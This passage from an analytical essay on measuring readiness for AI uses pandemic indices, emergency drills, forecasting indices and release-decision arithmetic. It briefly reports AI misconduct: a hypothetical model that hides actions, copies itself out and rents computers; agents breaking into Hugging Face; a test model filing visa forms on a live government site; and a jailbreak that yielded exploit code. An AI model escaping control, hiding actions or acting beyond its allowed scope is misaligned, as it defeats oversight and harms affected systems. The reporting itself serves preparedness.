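Here *u*ᵢ is the American death rate in age group *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the number of people of that age in the country. Suppose a country has 1 million people over 65 and 9 million younger people, and the American rates are 1% and 0.05%. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 + 4,500 = 14,500. If the country has 29,000 excess deaths, its ratio is 2.

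Before the age correction, index scores had almost no correlation with excess death rates (0.11). After the correction, the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess death rates. Among countries with the same income per person, each extra five points on the index was associated with a 0.21 lower ratio of deaths to the number expected at American death rates. That is 21,000 fewer deaths in a country where American rates would have meant 100,000.

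This is a big effect if it is real, but it depends on which estimate of excess deaths one uses. Many countries lack good death records, so modellers have to estimate the missing data. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the association disappeared. They point out that those two models rely more on reported deaths, which may be a good reason to prefer the Seattle model. Still, the result holds under only one of the three models, so it is not settled. Some of the team also worked at NTI, which helps produce the index.

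*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used the same institute's estimates but reached a different answer. It looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of them died in 177 countries, adjusting for age, income, population density and other conditions. None of the preparedness indices it tested, including this one, had a meaningful association with either outcome.

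### Preparedness or wealth

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that also matters for AI rankings. The study covered 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all of them, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the association mostly faded when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately. Advanced economies had higher average scores (57.9 against 47.4) and fewer excess deaths, so much of the apparent link was a difference between the two groups.

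Splitting 59 countries also leaves fewer in each group, so a modest real effect would be harder to detect. But Jang and colleagues could be right that the index indicates a country's general capacity better than it predicts deaths among countries at a similar level of development. The IMF and Oxford AI rankings also partly track income, so any test of an AI index against real harm should compare countries with similar incomes, rather than, for example, Kenya with Norway.

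Some of the index's components were more closely associated with mortality than others, and health system capacity contributed surprisingly little. In Ledesma and colleagues' analysis, the risk environment had the strongest correlation with the mortality ratio of any category (−0.59), and it was the only category whose association held with other estimates of excess deaths. Government effectiveness, which is part of the risk environment, had a correlation of −0.60. Jang and colleagues found that only early detection and the risk environment were statistically significantly associated with excess deaths in 2021.

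Bollyky and colleagues found that infections were lower where people trusted their government and, even more, where they trusted one another. If trust was the cause, raising every less trusting country to Denmark's level would have cut infections worldwide by about 13% for trust in government and about 40% for trust between people. But it is far from certain that trust was the cause, since trusting societies differ from others in many ways. Most of the variation in infection rates also remained unexplained.

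### How the total hid a zero

The index did take trust into account, although people often say it failed because it didn't. NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19*, a defence published early in the pandemic, points out that the United States had scored zero for public confidence in government. The country had also ranked 175th of 195 for access to healthcare. Its strong laboratories and disease surveillance outweighed these weaknesses in the total score.

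The problem is hard to fix by changing the weights. Abbey and colleagues suggested giving more weight to prevention and early detection, but the United States had scored 83.1 and 98.2 in those categories, so its total would have gone up. A rule excluding countries that score zero on public confidence from the top tier would have worked better in this case, but that judgment is made in hindsight.

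The GHS Index website gives two examples of other American strengths that proved much weaker in practice. The country had a national stockpile of protective equipment but had not properly refilled it after the 2009 flu pandemic. It also had excellent laboratories that could develop their own tests for the virus, but federal rules stopped them from doing so until 29 February 2020. Because the index measures national capacity, it did not capture years of cuts to local health departments, which do much of the public health work in the United States.

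Decisions also mattered. American leaders were overconfident at first, and for almost two years politicians argued in public about whether to believe health officials. Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023), in *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*, call the United States a clear outlier among highly prepared countries. Even with Ledesma and colleagues' corrections, the United States ranked 41st of 57 high-income countries. New Zealand, Iceland and Australia, all among the best, responded quickly and with good coordination.

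The same could happen with AI. A government might have a safety institute, an incident plan and the legal power to make a cloud company shut down a model, and get full marks for all three. If ministers then spend a week arguing about whether the threat is real, or half the public ignores a warning to stop using some service, those marks will have predicted very little. An assessor should report trust as a separate figure, so that high scores elsewhere can't offset it, and should check that no other rule prevents people from using a capacity the country has. Leaders' future decisions are harder to score, partly because an election can replace the leaders. Observing leaders in a simulated crisis is the closest an assessor can get to measuring how they will decide.

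### What an exercise can reveal

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a scenario that an organiser reveals in stages. In a live drill, they do the work, such as restoring a server from its backup or running a pump by hand. Both can expose problems that a list of resources would not show. For example, two agencies may each assume the other is in charge. The only engineer who knows the old control system may have retired. A minister may refuse to give an order without legal advice that takes two days to arrive.

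*Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on American government cybersecurity, makes this case against relying on checklists and response plans. Few countries had committed to such tests in public health before COVID-19. In the 2019 index, fewer than 5% had a visible requirement to test their emergency operations centres at least once a year.

Ledesma and colleagues found no clear association between the GHS Index's indicator for exercising response plans and deaths. They estimated that five extra points went with a mortality ratio 0.11 lower, but the range ran from 0.29 lower to 0.06 higher, which is compatible with either a useful effect or none. Since the index uses only public documents, the indicator probably captures whether a country holds exercises much better than how they went, so credit for an AI exercise should depend on its result.

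### Scoring an exercise by the clock

The simplest result to record is time. Observers measure how long it takes from the start of the simulated attack until somebody recognises it, someone with the authority to act makes a decision, the people affected receive instructions they can use, and the service works again. Suppose two water companies run the same live drill, and each has enough water in its tanks for 24 hours.

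| Hours after the attack begins | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Detect: staff recognise the attack | 2 | 4 |
| Decide: a manager orders the pumps off the network | 11 | 5 |
| Communicate: hospitals receive usable instructions | 12 | 7 |
| Recover: the pumps work again | 29 | 21 |

Company A ran out of water five hours before its pumps restarted. It noticed the attack sooner than company B, but took nine hours to decide what to do, while company B took one. If company A had also decided within an hour, and the later work had taken just as long, it too would have recovered after 21 hours. The main problem is probably that nobody on the night shift is allowed to disconnect the pumps, which better detection software or more engineers would not fix.

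A tabletop exercise can measure how long participants take to decide and to send the message, but not how long recovery takes, because they can just declare that repairs will take six hours. Speed can also be misleading, since a manager who shuts everything down at every alarm will always decide quickly. Organisers should therefore include some false alarms and count the needless shutdowns. They should also keep the date secret so that staff can't prepare for it.

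A single success is weak evidence of readiness. Even if a company passes all five of five independent drills, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). This is a reason to run small, frequent drills rather than one large exercise every few years.

### Rehearsing for AI emergencies

Emergency planning for AI is recent. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) defined AI emergency preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for urgent national security threats related to AI, and borrowed ideas from pandemic planning and counter-terrorism. CNAS (2025), a US security policy think tank, said the US government needs to strengthen its incident response, its awareness of emerging risks and its ability to adapt policy quickly.

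For loss of control, the most detailed work on what is missing comes from RAND. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found gaps that match the stages of the clock quite well:

- Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and experts don't agree on which warning signs matter most.
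- No clear threshold exists for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- Firewalls and other ordinary security tools may not be enough to contain the system, especially if it has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

They recommend that developers write down how staff should escalate a warning and test that procedure in regular exercises. They also want governments to consider requiring companies to report AI risks and incidents.

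Without a threshold for declaring an emergency, nobody can say when officials should have acted, which makes it hard to time their decision. An exercise could help find one. An organiser could give 12 officials the same evidence in stages: first that a model has hidden an action from its developer, then that it has copied itself to an outside server, and finally that it is renting more computers. Each official would privately write down the stage at which they would declare an emergency. If five chose the first stage and seven chose the third, their government would have no working threshold, even if its plan states one.

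*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on exercises that RAND also ran itself, four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In each run, participants played the committee of senior officials that advises an American president on security crises, and had to recommend a response. Running one scenario several times is good practice because it helps to separate the effects of the plan from the effects of who takes part. However, the participants were simulating the government, so their performance is weak evidence of how the real one would act.

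*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives weighed how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. This is useful practice for people who might have to pass an emergency law, but it can't measure recovery, because lawmakers don't restart power stations. Japan's finance minister said in October that the G7 group of rich democracies also intended to rehearse AI risks to the financial system, though officials had not announced a date (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026). For either kind of exercise to be useful as a measurement, the organisers would need to publish how long each decision took, what the participants knew at the time and what they have since changed.

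Companies hold exercises too, and the purpose of these exercises needs checking, because a company could become very good at surviving public anger after an AI disaster without getting any better at preventing one. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reports that leading AI companies are running war games that seem to prepare them for a political backlash.

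Real incidents are a harsher test than exercises, and responses to them can be timed in the same way. Hugging Face took at most five days to detect the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, compared with nine for OpenAI. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts another case, in which an Anthropic model in testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. Nobody processed them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government. To judge the government's readiness from this case, an assessor would want to know whether the department had noticed anything odd before Anthropic told it.

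Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life as companies build agents into complex systems. The White House has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and in October it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. According to Hoefer, three US agencies also published voluntary practices for incident response that month. Once the reporting channel exists, it will take little effort to test it by sending a realistic report at two on a Sunday morning and timing how long it takes to reach an official who can act on it.

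### Watching workers adjust

Job loss needs a different kind of test, because it happens over years and no drill can imitate it. An assessor can instead follow workers in an occupation that is already shrinking and see where they end up.

Call centres are one of the best current examples. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts global call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The last eight quarterly readings are the only ones of the 70 since 2009 that show fewer workers than a year before. The decline began in high-income countries.

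Revelio Labs also found that, in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call-centre workers who changed jobs took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success (helping clients get more from a product), or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. The number of better office jobs is still growing in those countries, but most former call-centre workers don't get them.

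These figures measure adaptation more directly than an index of savings and transferable skills like Manning and Aguirre's, because they record what people did rather than what they seem able to do. They can still overstate how well a country has adapted, because the shares describe people who moved to another job and may leave out those who found none. Suppose 1,000 workers leave call centres, and a year later 700 have new jobs at 90% of their old pay and 300 have no job. The 700 have lost 10% of their earnings, but the whole group earns 0.7 × 90% = 63% of what it did before, a loss of 37%. A government that wants to know how well its people cope should publish the figure for the whole group.

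The shock has also been mild so far. A fall of 5.3% in roughly two and a half years is about 2% a year, which many employers could manage by not refilling jobs when people leave. Workers who cope with that may not cope if an employer replaces half its staff in a year.

None of this establishes how much of the decline AI caused. Revelio Labs observes that the decline coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. It also compares call centres with other office and administrative work in middle-income countries. Employment in the two used to move together, but after the launch of ChatGPT it stalled or fell in call centres while it kept growing in the other work. Anything that affected both equally, such as a general slowdown, could not explain this difference, but something particular to call centres could, such as customers switching to apps or companies cutting back after hiring too many people.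 The operators' own plans also mix AI with other causes. TP, one of the largest operators, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a programme of both AI and ordinary cost-cutting.

AI could create call-centre jobs in some countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when software helps people work across languages. An American company might then move work from the United States to Manila. Those jobs would have moved partly because of AI, even though AI had not replaced any workers.

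The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing. This doesn't contradict the global decline, since one country can gain while the total falls, and the industry includes IT and other office services besides call centres. Changes in headcount therefore don't measure AI's effect, and even a growing industry may have been affected by it.

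To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to know which employers introduced it and when. They could then compare call centres that adopted AI early with similar ones, serving similar customers in the same country, that adopted it later. The cause matters less for helping people who have lost their jobs, because they need income and a way into another job whether their work went to a chatbot or to a cheaper office abroad. But researchers do need to know the cause to forecast how the same workers would fare under more capable AI, because only the part of the decline caused by AI should grow with its capabilities.

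## Forecasting whether readiness will come in time

Drills and past shocks are evidence about a company's or country's current capacity. Answering Brundage's separate question, whether it is on course to be ready by the time it matters, requires a forecast. Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of how likely future events are, has tried to turn such forecasts into a measurement with its AGI Readiness Index.

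### Questions for an oracle

A direct forecast of "readiness for AGI in 2030" isn't useful, because no event would settle whether it was right. Metaculus therefore asks several precise questions instead and combines the forecasts into one score, as Hickman explains in *Announcing Indexes* (2025). *Predictions as public works project* describes this as a way to avoid a common problem with single forecasting questions, which tend to be either too narrow to be useful or too loosely worded to forecast.

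Metaculus chose the questions at a workshop in November 2024 at The Curve, an AI conference. Its draft set, introduced in Metaculus' *The Curve*, ranged from governance to energy demands and social resilience. Participants had to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and name three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before it did. They debated the suggestions, and each participant distributed ten points among them. Two of the resulting eight questions tied for first place. One was about legislation requiring developers to comply with their safety frameworks, accept outside audits and be transparent. The other was about a public list of AI safety incidents.

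Other questions concern whether frontier developers will collaborate on safety research and whether any of them will release a model that no outsider has tested for dangerous abilities. When it launched the index, Metaculus was also finalising a question about a global treaty to share AI's benefits.

Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* describes its questions as covering societal, technological and regulatory preparedness, so it combines developer readiness with societal readiness. Some questions depend on both, since a law on audits requires a government to pass it and developers to give auditors access. But none of these five questions measures whether a hospital could keep operating during a cyberattack or whether a clerk could find another job.

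### From probabilities to a score

Hickman describes the score as a weighted average on a scale from −100 to 100. The size of a question's weight reflects how informative it is compared with the others, and the sign reflects whether a Yes would be good or bad news. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of a Yes to question *i* and *w*ᵢ is its signed weight, the formula that fits this description is

index = 100 × Σ *w*ᵢ(2*p*ᵢ − 1) / Σ |*w*ᵢ|

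The term 2*p*ᵢ − 1 turns a probability into a number between −1 (certainly No) and 1 (certainly Yes). The index reaches 100 only if every answer is certain to be good news, and −100 only if every answer is certain to be bad news. A plain average of the probabilities would not work here because it could never be negative. Metaculus uses a plain average in its *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, where higher probabilities mean a greater threat.

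Here is a small example with three invented questions about 2030.

| Question | Weight | Chance of Yes | Weight × (2*p* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the law require outside tests for dangerous abilities? | 4 | 30% | −1.6 |
| Will most hospitals hold a yearly cyberattack drill? | 3 | 60% | 0.6 |
| Will thieves have stolen a frontier model's weights? | −3 | 40% | 0.6 |

The last column adds up to −0.4. The weights, ignoring their signs, add up to 10, so the index is 100 × −0.4 / 10 = −4. If forecasters then raise the chance of a theft from 40% to 60%, the index falls to −16.

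Hickman calls the index "in some sense" a forecast of its own final value, which fits the formula. The −4 is the probability-weighted average of the possible final scores. The index can't end at −4, because with these weights it can only end at −100, −40, −20, 20, 40 or 100. A score of zero means that the expected good and bad news balance. It isn't a pass mark, because nobody has worked out how many good answers would be enough.

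### What forecasters expect

Forecasts on individual questions have been mostly discouraging. Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other* stood at 11% in June 2026. *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025), for which Yes is the worse outcome, rose from 60% in October 2025 to 75% in June 2026. Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025), which matches one of the two top questions, stood at 50% in October 2025.

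If the score included only these three questions, weighted equally, it would be −43. The rise from 60% to 75% alone lowered it by ten points. Metaculus' own total includes five other questions and uses unequal weights, so it could be quite different.

None of the three questions can resolve before 2029, because they concern that year or 1 January 2030. A related question, on whether at least one leading AI company will have no internal safety team, has already resolved in part. In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 64% chance that this would be true in 2026, and it resolved Yes. Yet by June 2026 they had lowered their forecast for 2030 from 37% to 28%.

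Few people make these forecasts, and the results can swing a lot. One example is Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025), a question about whether experts will think alignment techniques are sufficient. The median was 24% among the first 14 forecasters in January 2025 and 30% among 25 forecasters by March. It then reached 41% in September and fell to 20% by June 2026. Some of that movement may be a sensible response to news, but a change of a few points over a week probably means very little.

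### Where the score can mislead

The weights reflect the judgement of participants at one workshop. Hickman calls them tentative and hopes readers will disagree with them. Different weights can change the score a great deal. In the invented example, if participants had given outside tests a weight of 1 and theft a weight of −6, the same forecasts would have produced a score of +14 instead of −4.

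The choice of questions matters as much, because accurate forecasts cannot correct a slanted list. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* raises this concern about the democracy index, whose questions come from a group that describes itself as nonpartisan. Metaculus could ask nurses, network engineers and regulators to set their own weights, then publish the score under each set. It has already timed some of its democracy forecasts to coincide with surveys of political scientists and the public so that readers could compare them.

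Overlap between questions causes a different problem. The workshop's participants wanted questions that were as independent as possible, but a government that requires audits is also more likely to keep a list of incidents, and its law would make an untested release less likely, so one election could settle all three questions. Suppose an index has eight equally weighted questions, each with a 50% chance of good news. Its score is zero whether or not the questions overlap, but the chance that all eight go badly is 1 in 256 if they are independent and 1 in 2 if they all depend on the same election. Anyone preparing for the worst case needs to know how likely it is, so an index should come with the range of likely final scores.

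A law can also pass without anyone enforcing it. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Before 1 January 2029, will either the U.S. or UK enact* is about tax incentives for companies that pass an independent security audit of their AI models. It resolves Yes once such a law is enacted, even if no company ever has an audit. If a law has a 40% chance of passing, and a 50% chance that a regulator enforces it once passed, the chance of an enforced law is only 20%, which lowers the question's score from −20 to −60. A better question would be whether a regulator has penalised anyone under the law by a given date.

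The hardest problem to fix is that a forecast for 2030 differs from a forecast for 2030 *given that AGI has arrived*. The workshop participants assumed AGI, but the questions they produced don't. Suppose forecasters see a 40% chance of AGI by 2030. They think a law on audits has a 20% chance of existing in that case, and a 60% chance otherwise. Their overall forecast for the law is

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44.

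The index would use 44%, although the law's probability in a world with AGI is 20%. The law might be less likely in that world because AGI arrives sooner where no rules slow developers down. The index could instead understate the law's probability if the approach of AGI frightened legislators into acting. The only way to tell which error applies is to ask forecasters how likely the law is if AGI arrives.

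Metaculus sometimes asks people to forecast the same thing twice, once assuming that a condition holds and once assuming that it doesn't. In one pair, 15 forecasters expected AGI in May 2030 if three AI labs constrained capabilities before 2026, and in April 2028 if they didn't. The labs didn't, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast, and nobody can check its accuracy. A world in which three labs agree to hold back probably differs in other ways too, so the two-year gap doesn't show that constraints would delay AGI by two years.

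### Choosing questions by what their answers would change

Hickman says the index was partly inspired by conditional trees, a method from the Forecasting Research Institute for finding the questions most valuable for forecasting some ultimate outcome. Forecasters estimate the outcome, then estimate it again under each possible answer to a candidate question. A question is valuable if its answer would change the estimate a lot.

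Let *P* be the current probability of the ultimate outcome, *q* the chance that the candidate question resolves Yes, and *P*(yes) and *P*(no) the revised probabilities. One simple measure of value is the expected change:

*q* × |*P*(yes) − *P*| + (1 − *q*) × |*P*(no) − *P*|

Suppose the ultimate question is whether a city could restore its water within a day of an AI-enabled attack, and forecasters put the probability at 50%.

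| Candidate question | Chance of Yes | Estimate if Yes | Estimate if No | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the country pass an AI security law? | 50% | 52% | 48% | 2 points |
| Will the water company pass a surprise drill? | 20% | 90% | 40% | 16 points |

The drill is eight times as informative, although a workshop might well have preferred the law because it sounds more important. A question whose answer everyone already knows scores close to zero on this measure. The workshop's participants made the same point informally when they discussed which questions would be wasted on an oracle.

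Conditional forecasts require an exact definition of the ultimate outcome and two extra estimates for every candidate, often about situations nobody has seen. Hickman wanted to avoid both requirements, and accepts that the weights in an index can even be "vibes-based". Such weights are fine for starting a discussion. If a government or developer would act on the measurement, it would be worth using conditional forecasts to set at least the largest weights, since those affect the score most.

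### Ready by when

Predicting whether preparation will be in time requires forecasting both the preparation and AI progress, which determines the deadline. Forecasters disagree widely about AI progress, and some have changed their minds quickly.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He changed his forecast partly because of progress in mathematics, where AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research suits current systems even better than mathematics does, because developers mostly want methods that work and care little about new theory. He also cites METR, which concluded after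 three months inside Anthropic that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year before, probably mostly because of AI.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts his median date for full automation at 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He doubts that AI systems with a fixed supply of computing power could keep speeding up AI research for long enough to produce ten years of progress in about six months. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks AI better than any human expert will more likely than not arrive before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20%.

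The effect on a judgement of readiness is easy to show. Imagine a country with 1,000 hospitals and waterworks. In December 2026, 200 of them can run for a week without outside networks, and the country prepares another 100 each year. It will finish at the end of 2034. Taking each date to mean the start of the year:

| | Patel's 2030 | Erdil's 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Years left | 3 | 13 |
| Sites ready by then | 500 | 1,000 |
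| Sites a year needed to finish in time | 267 | 62 |
| In time? | No | Yes |

The country's preparation is the same in both columns. Even if it worked faster, it might not be ready in time if Patel's date is right. If AI tools doubled its rate from 2028, it would still have only 700 sites ready by the start of 2030.

A country on track to be ready before Erdil's median date of 2040 could still be late, because a median leaves a 50% chance that full automation comes earlier. Erdil also gives a 20% chance of AI better than any expert before 2029. If such AI would soon lead to full automation, the chance that full automation arrives before the country is ready lies between 20% and 50%. Drawing a straight line between those points puts it at about 36%. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that either one calls for a workable plan.

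These forecasts are also about different things. Full automation presumably includes physical work, so it could come well after AI surpasses experts at desk work. People who have just changed their minds may be more likely to write about it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many recently shortened forecasts but notes that there are many sceptics too. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel replied to a reader who said the claims didn't match their daily use of AI at work. Patel agreed that models still lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity.

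Neither date is the right deadline for every threat. Attackers do not need superintelligence to shut down a waterworks, and the relevant ability may arrive years before full automation. Forecasters could therefore replace the date with the arrival of that ability, and ask whether 90% of the country's waterworks will be able to run their pumps by hand when a developer first reports a model that can break into well-protected systems unaided. The answer would directly measure whether preparation came in time, even if AI arrived early. The difficulty is defining the event so that nobody can dispute when it happened. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's conclusion on 1 September 2026 that Astra was Critical would have been a reasonable candidate.

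## Using both measures in a release decision

A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release it, when, and to whom. Both kinds of readiness affect the answer, because anyone who wants to do harm with the model has to get past the developer's safeguards and then past everyone else's defences. Suppose people try to misuse a model 1,000 times a year, the safeguards let 1% of attempts through, and society stops 90% of those. The number that succeed is

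1,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 1.

If society stops only half of the attempts that reach it, the developer must let through no more than 0.2% of the 1,000 attempts to keep successes to one. If the model has no safeguards, all 1,000 attempts reach society, and 100 succeed if society stops 90% of them. Society would have to stop 99.9% to keep successes to one.

More generally, let *N* be the number of attempts, *m* the share of attacks that society fails to stop, and *T* the number of successes that people are willing to tolerate. The largest share that the safeguards can let through is

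*T* / (*N* × *m*).

With 1,000 attempts and one tolerable success, that gives:

| Share society stops | Most the safeguards can let through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |

A developer can relax its safeguards very little when a country is only moderately resilient. If the country stops half of all attacks, the safeguards need to be almost as strict as if it stopped none, but raising the share it stops from 90% to 99% relaxes the requirement tenfold.

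### What the calculation assumes

The multiplication works only if the two defences are independent, meaning that attempts that get past the safeguards are no harder for society to stop than any others. They probably aren't independent, because a skilled attacker is more likely to beat both. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 attempts come from experts, and only these get past the safeguards. If society would stop 898 of the other 990 attempts but only 2 of the experts' 10, it would still stop 90% overall, but eight attacks would succeed instead of the one expected if the defences were independent.

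It also assumes that someone knows the two rates. If the safeguards might let through from 0.5% to 2%, and society might stop from 80% to 95%, the estimate ranges from 0.25 to 4 successes a year. Even if both rates are right, one success a year is an average, and the chance of at least one in a given year is about 63%.

The number of attempts isn't fixed either. If an equally capable model without safeguards is available, the 990 people whom the developer blocked can use that instead. Society stops 90% of them, leaving 99 successes. With the original one, the total is 100, the same as if the developer had no safeguards. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, so good safeguards would hold the total down for about that long. If society goes from stopping 90% of attempts to stopping 95% before the unguarded model arrives, it will face 50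 successes instead of 100.

The calculation also leaves out harm from lawful use, such as the loss of clerks' jobs, because there a safeguard has nothing to block.

Despite these problems, the calculation is useful for deciding what kind of release to consider. One reasonable scheme is:

| | Society can handle the ability | Society cannot handle it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are good enough | Release generally | Release to defenders first, and publish the condition for going wider |
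| Safeguards fall short | Release only to customers the developer can check, while it improves them | Don't release; secure the weights and warn defenders |

"Good enough" should be tied to a stated threat. A model might qualify for general release when judged on pathogen risk, but only for release to defenders when judged on its ability to attack software. The developer can sometimes release it to the public with that ability blocked.

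### Setting safeguards by society's resilience

Gandhi and colleagues suggest using their Societal Capacity Assessment Framework in the risk assessments developers make before release. Microsoft and Google DeepMind have both acknowledged the premise that harm depends on social conditions as well as on the model. The next step would be for developers to make their safeguards stricter where society is less prepared.

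A developer might vary its safeguards by country because the same safeguards protect people better in some countries than in others. If the safeguards let through 1% of attempted attacks everywhere, 10 of every 1,000 attempts get through. A country that stops 90% of those would suffer one successful attack, and a country that stops half would suffer five. Strict safeguards also block legitimate work, so a developer might relax them for some users where the risk is lower.

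Critics can reply that this moves responsibility from the company to the public. Suppose a government spends heavily on cyber defence and raises the share of attacks it stops from 50% to 90%. If the developer responds by letting through 1% instead of 0.2%, the country still suffers one successful attack a year. Taxpayers have paid for a benefit that went to the developer and its customers. A developer can avoid this by adding protection where a country's defences are weak, but never going below a common minimum where they are strong.

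But that answer would also give people in poorly defended countries, many of them poor, a more restricted product, and their security staff might lose the tool they need most. No setting treats everyone alike, because uniform safeguards leave these countries more exposed to harm, while stricter safeguards give them less access. The developer could help by giving verified defenders there fuller access than the general public gets, but it would need someone local to confirm which hospitals and water companies were real.

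The strongest objection to varying safeguards by country is that attacks cross borders. Suppose the developer lets through 1% of attempts from a well-defended country and 0.2% from a country that stops only half of those that get through. An attacker targeting the second country can avoid its stricter setting by opening an account in the first. Out of a thousand attempts, ten would then get past the developer and five would succeed, compared with one under the stricter setting. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't maintain local settings at all.

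For cyberattacks, a developer should therefore set its safeguards by the weakest society its users can reach, which in practice means one strict standard for the whole world. Local settings make more sense when the harm stays near the user. If a country has few doctors to correct bad advice, for example, a developer could make a health assistant there refer people to a clinic sooner. Gandhi and colleagues call the framework a preliminary input to risk assessment, which seems right. A developer can use it to decide where to look for trouble, but the figures for most countries are too rough to put into the formula above.

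### Restricted releases in 2026

In practice, developers and governments have adjusted who gets a model more often than they have adjusted safeguards by country. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, for defensive security work. This is close to the top right box of the table because defenders get the full ability while everyone else gets a version that blocks it.

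Three days later the US government applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they now need controls to establish who their users are. Nationality is a poor guide to readiness, since the restrictions covered a nurse in Nairobi and a security engineer at a German power company but not a criminal with an American passport.

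The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If so, society already had to cope with models that could do this, and withdrawing Fable 5 for 19 days did little to protect anyone. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could repeat the test.

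The suspension was meant to protect the public, but it also set back societal readiness. The Glasswing partners were using Mythos 5, one of the best tools for finding flaws, to defend systems. They lost it on 12 June, and the government approved its return to a set of American organisations only on 26 June, so people whose job was to fix flaws went two weeks without it.

Before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that spots dangerous requests and blocks them. It stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The remaining share, under 1%, should not be used as the 1% in the opening calculation, because it covers only one known technique and attackers will try others. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

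With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has started drafting a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Its current proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

The first criterion would have settled much of the argument in June. But none of the four covers how well the likely targets could cope, so a fifth would be worth adding. A jailbreak that helps people attack a type of pump controller is far more serious if half the country's waterworks use that controller and can't update it.

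OpenAI had a similar experience that month. It launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a preview for about 20 companies, at the US government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios reported that the government had approved the participants, while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government, which leaves unclear who made the decision. OpenAI described the process as one in which it sends names and the government gives feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

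OpenAI had judged that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce one that worked. OpenAI had used 700,000 hours of processor time attacking its own safeguards and planned two more weeks of testing by people. It objected to the government's process as a long-term arrangement because the process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners".

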